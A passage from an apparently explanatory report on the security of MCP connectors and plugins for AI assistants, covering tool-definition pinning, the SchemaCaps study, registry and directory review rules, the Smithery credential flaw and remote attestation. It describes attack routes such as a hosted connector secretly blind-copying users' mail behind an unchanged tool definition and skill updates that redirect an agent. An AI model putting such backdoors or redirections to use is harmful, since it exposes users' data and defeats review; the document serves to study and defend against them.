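| The AI application can see | It cannot see |
|---|---|
| The server's address and certificate | The code and its dependencies |
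| Tool names, descriptions and input formats | Whether the code has changed since the last request |
| The requests it sends and the answers it receives | Where else the server sends the data |

The certificate shows that the application has reached the right domain over an encrypted connection, but the vendor can run new code without a new certificate.

*ETDI* (2025), a proposal for signed tool definitions, notes that applications typically do not fetch and check a tool's definition again before each call. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server can specify how long its tool list will stay current, but this time is an estimate and the server may change the list sooner.

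### Pinning tool definitions

An application can at least detect changes to the tool definitions it receives from a connector. When the user approves the connector, the application fetches the list of tools, puts it in a standard order and saves a hash of it. Whenever it receives the list again, it hashes the new list in the same way and compares the two hashes. If they differ, it blocks the changed tools and asks the user to approve the new definitions.

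The hash has to cover input formats as well as descriptions. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of Desktop Commander, a connector that runs commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its command tool accepted a command and a time limit and rejected any other field. Version 0.1.35 added a "shell" field, which selects the program that interprets the command. Every old request still worked, but a safety rule written for one interpreter might not work with another.

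Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight MCP clients and scanners and found none that asked for approval again when a tool's input format widened, though they could not determine how two of them behaved. VS Code kept the approval as long as the tool's identifier stayed the same. Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, had an optional check that flagged any change. The scanner mcp-scan had pinned only descriptions, so it would have missed the new shell field.

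Pinning everything produces many approval requests. The researchers collected 604 releases of 39 MCP servers and compared each tool with its previous version. The table shows how often each of four rules would have triggered an approval request for an existing tool.

| Rule | When it asks again | Requests for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Pin descriptions and input formats | Either one changes | 2,004 |
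| Pin input formats only | The input format changes | 1,197 |
| Check compatibility | Some old requests would no longer work | 617 |
| SchemaCaps | The tool may accept something it did not accept before | 645 |

The compatibility rule triggers the fewest approval requests, but it misses the changes that matter most. Of the 580 changes that kept old requests valid, 412 let the tool accept new values or fields. The researchers judged that at least 76 of these affected an argument that controls something important, such as where data goes or which project the tool acts on.

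SchemaCaps instead compares the values each argument can take. The old approval carries over only if, for every argument *a*,

new values(*a*) ⊆ old values(*a*).

SchemaCaps treats "absent" as a possible value for a field. The shell field could previously only be absent and can now be any text, so SchemaCaps prompts the user. If an optional field becomes compulsory, the tool gains no new power and the approval carries over, even though some old requests will fail. SchemaCaps also prompts the user when an input format links several arguments through conditions, because it does not try to decide those cases itself.

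In a test on 600 generated changes, an earlier version of the rule silently accepted 27 of the 330 that widened a tool's powers. The corrected version accepted none. A prototype added about half a millisecond to each call. The study covered only connectors that run locally, so hosted ones may need more or fewer approvals.

### If postmark-mcp had been a hosted connector

Suppose the publisher of postmark-mcp had run the connector on his own server and put his hidden blind copy there. The server would have added the blind copy after receiving the request and returned the usual confirmation. The tool's definition would still have listed only a recipient, a subject and a text, so every pinned hash would have matched.

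Ameur and colleagues tested this kind of change in a staged attack. They changed the behaviour but kept the definition identical, and the change got past every rule, including full pinning. *MCP-38* lists a backdoor behind an unchanged interface separately from a swapped description. Of the two, pinning can detect only the swapped description.

Investigators would also have had less evidence. Snyk could compare two published versions of the npm package, but only the operator has the code of a hosted connector. He could copy one customer's mail for an hour and then restore the old code. A researcher with a test account might never see the malicious behaviour. The customer's best evidence would be the mail provider's record of sent messages, if that record shows blind copies.

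Hosting does make repairs faster. An honest vendor who removes malicious code from a hosted connector protects all its users at once, with no installed copies to clean up.

### What the official MCP Registry checks

The official MCP Registry, which is still in preview, mainly checks that publishers are entitled to the names they use. According to Model Context Protocol, a publisher who logs in through GitHub may use names with a prefix that identifies their account. Only an owner of a GitHub organisation may publish under its name, which prevents ordinary members from overwriting its entries. A company can also use its own domain name after placing a public key in its DNS records or on its website.

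The Registry then checks the link between the name and the software. The rules below come from Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* and its guide to remote servers.

| The entry points to | What the Registry checks | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| An npm or PyPI package | The package contains the connector's registered name | Dependencies with version ranges |
| A container image | A label in the image contains the registered name | The contents, if the entry uses a movable tag |
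| An MCPB file, a bundle for one-click installation | The address contains "mcp" and the entry includes a SHA-256 hash | Nothing in the file, if the application checks the hash |
| A hosted connector | Nothing about who controls the address | All of the code |

The Registry leaves it to the application to check the MCPB hash. Its check on container images also had a gap until version 1.7.9. When an image service refused the Registry's request because of too much traffic, the Registry accepted the publisher's claim without checking the label, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026). OSV lists the flaw as low severity.

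For a hosted connector, a name such as com.example/mail proves that the publisher controls example.com, but the listed address can be on another domain. Several publishers can list the same address. Users should therefore compare the domain in the name with the domain in the address.

Model Context Protocol requires a unique version number for each entry, rejects version ranges and does not let publishers edit an entry's version or other metadata later. These rules help with packages, but for a hosted connector they keep only the listing unchanged. The vendor can still change the connector's code every day without changing the listed version or address.

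The Registry's operators remove malware when they learn of it, but Model Context Protocol tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The Registry leaves security scanning to package registries and to the catalogues that reuse its data. A purely hosted connector is not in a package registry, so any scanning is left to the catalogues.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic review connectors

OpenAI and Anthropic both run directories of connectors for their assistants. Their rules differ most when a developer changes a tool's definition.

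| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of who runs the server | The publisher verifies its identity and places a token on the server's domain | No proof of domain ownership |
| Check before listing | Automated checks, then a review with test cases | An automatic scan; reviewers test every tool only for the "Verified" label |
| Changed tool definition | The old definition stays in use until the new one passes automated checks | The developer deploys the change without resubmitting |
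| Changed code behind the same definition | Takes effect immediately | Takes effect immediately |

Under OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, developers must provide five test cases in which the connector should work and three in which it should not act. After publication, OpenAI scans the server daily. If a mail connector adds a field for blind copies, users keep the old definition until the new one passes.

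This check does not cover the server code behind the definition. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* says that "OpenAI retains the definition, not a copy of your server implementation", and that a server-only fix needs no new scan or submission. The hosted version of the postmark attack would therefore pass the check.

OpenAI used to review changes to definitions more strictly. In August 2026, jbrodriguez asked on OpenAI's forum why a small change to a description had not reached users (*How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*), and was told that each such change needed a new submission and approval. OpenAI now uses automated checks to decide most cases, which speeds up legitimate fixes but gives people fewer chances to notice a bad change.

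Anthropic scans each submitted connector for policy compliance and normally lists it with a "Community" label. Under its criteria, tool descriptions may not contain hidden instructions or interfere with other tools. Connectors that many users may find useful can receive a closer review and the "Verified" label. Anthropic warns that this label "isn't a security audit" and that the developer can change the tools after review.

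It is unclear how often Anthropic re-reviews listed connectors. Anthropic promises "initial and ongoing reviews" in its directory policy, but in July 2026 its guide *Manage your listing after publishing* said there was "no scheduled re-review". The current version omits that sentence but still allows developers to change tools without resubmitting.

Users can also add custom connectors that neither company has reviewed. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, the organisation is responsible for vetting them, and only administrators and owners can publish them to a workspace. Anthropic says an owner normally has to add a directory connector before staff on Claude's business plans can use it. These controls let a company choose its vendors but not the version of the code each vendor runs.

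### Plugins, skills and editor extensions

A plugin can bundle connectors with skills, which are written instructions that an agent loads for a particular task. An update to a skill can redirect the agent without changing any code.

Anthropic's directory follows a branch or tag in the developer's repository. When the developer pushes a change, Anthropic repeats the validation and security scan from the first submission. If the new version fails or has to wait for a reviewer, the directory keeps offering the last published version. Installed copies detect updates by the plugin's version number.

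OpenAI requires a new upload and review when a developer changes a plugin's skills, and the developer must then publish the approved version. An attacker who has stolen only push access to the code could therefore submit an update to Anthropic's directory, but not to OpenAI's. Anthropic's scan and any further review would then have to stop the malicious update.

Neither process pins everything that a plugin starts. Anthropic accepts a local server only as part of a plugin. If the plugin starts that server with an npx command that names no version, the server can change while the plugin's files stay the same. OpenAI's public directory refuses plugins with lifecycle hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments). Developers who need hooks can ask users to install the plugin by hand, which bypasses the directory's review.

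Neither company's publishing steps include a signature made with the developer's own key, so users rely on the directory to deliver the version it checked. Microsoft's VS Code marketplace signs each extension itself, and the editor verifies the signature during installation. The signature shows the file came from the marketplace unchanged, but a trojanised update published there would also carry one.

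VS Code updates extensions automatically by default. Users can turn this off for a single extension or install an earlier version, and administrators can enforce a list of permitted extensions and versions. For connectors, a company can run a private registry that uses the Model Context Protocol's published interface and lists only the servers the company has approved. Pinning an extension to one version protects the user from changes to its files, but not from changes to a hosted service it contacts.

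### The Smithery flaw of June 2025

An attacker can also change a hosted connector by breaking into the company that hosts it. In June 2025, GitGuardian found a way to do this at Smithery, a service that builds and runs MCP servers for their developers.

Developers gave Smithery a repository and a settings file that named the folder to build from. Smithery did not check that this folder was inside the repository. GitGuardian named the repository's parent folder, which was the home folder of the account that ran the builds. The build then gave GitGuardian's code access to that folder, which contained a credential for Fly.io, the cloud company that ran Smithery's servers.

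Smithery needed the credential only to store container images, but anyone who held it could also run any command on the machines hosting 3,243 applications, most of them MCP servers. To demonstrate the danger, GitGuardian recorded the traffic to one server and found a client's key for a web search service in it. An attacker could have collected such keys from thousands of customers.

GitGuardian reported the flaw on 13 June. Smithery replaced the credential and deployed a partial fix the next day, then completed the fix on 15 June. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

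An attacker would not have needed to change any connector's source code or tool definitions, or take over its publishing account. Developers who reviewed every change to their own servers could still have lost control of them. Users can limit the damage by giving hosted connectors narrow, short-lived credentials. GitGuardian noted that most of the servers relied instead on long-lived keys, which a thief can use for longer.

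### Proving what code a remote server runs

Remote attestation could give users some of the evidence that hosting takes away. It relies on processors that isolate a program from the rest of the machine, including the hosting company's own software. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes how one such technology produces evidence for a distant user. Combined with a public log, the check would work as follows:

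1. The processor hashes the code and data that the server loads at the start. This hash is called a measurement.
2. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, using a key rooted in the chip. The server can add data of its own, such as a hash of its connection key, to tie the report to that connection.
3. The AI application verifies the signature.
4. It compares the measurement with one that it trusts.
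5. It confirms that the measurement is in a public, append-only log, so that the vendor cannot secretly run special code for one customer.

Apple already combines attested hardware with a public log in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some AI requests from its devices.

If an attacker had restarted a connector hosted at Smithery with altered code, the connector's measurement would have changed and the application would have refused to connect. The check would not have helped if the approved software itself accepted commands from the host.

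The trusted measurement in step 4 is hard to obtain because someone has to audit the source code, build it and get exactly the same result as the vendor. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can reproduce such builds, notes that this takes more time and expertise than most users have. Most users would need to rely on independent rebuilders, who face the same obstacles as they do with ordinary packages.

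Attestation also doesn't show whether code is malicious. The extra line in postmark-mcp would have changed the measurement, but a reviewer would still have had to recognise the line as malicious. The measurement covers only what the server loads at startup, so a program could fetch an attacker's email address later without changing the measurement.

Proposals for MCP have so far concentrated on signed documents. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes that each server publish one at a fixed web address, where applications can check it before connecting. The signature could be verified using a known key, a certificate or a log like Sigstore's. It shows who vouches for the server, but without hardware attestation it does not prove which code is running. According to the proposal, public MCP servers did not publish these documents in May 2026. OpenAI's and Anthropic's review requirements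 do not include hardware attestation, so users of their directories normally have to take the vendor's word for which code is running.
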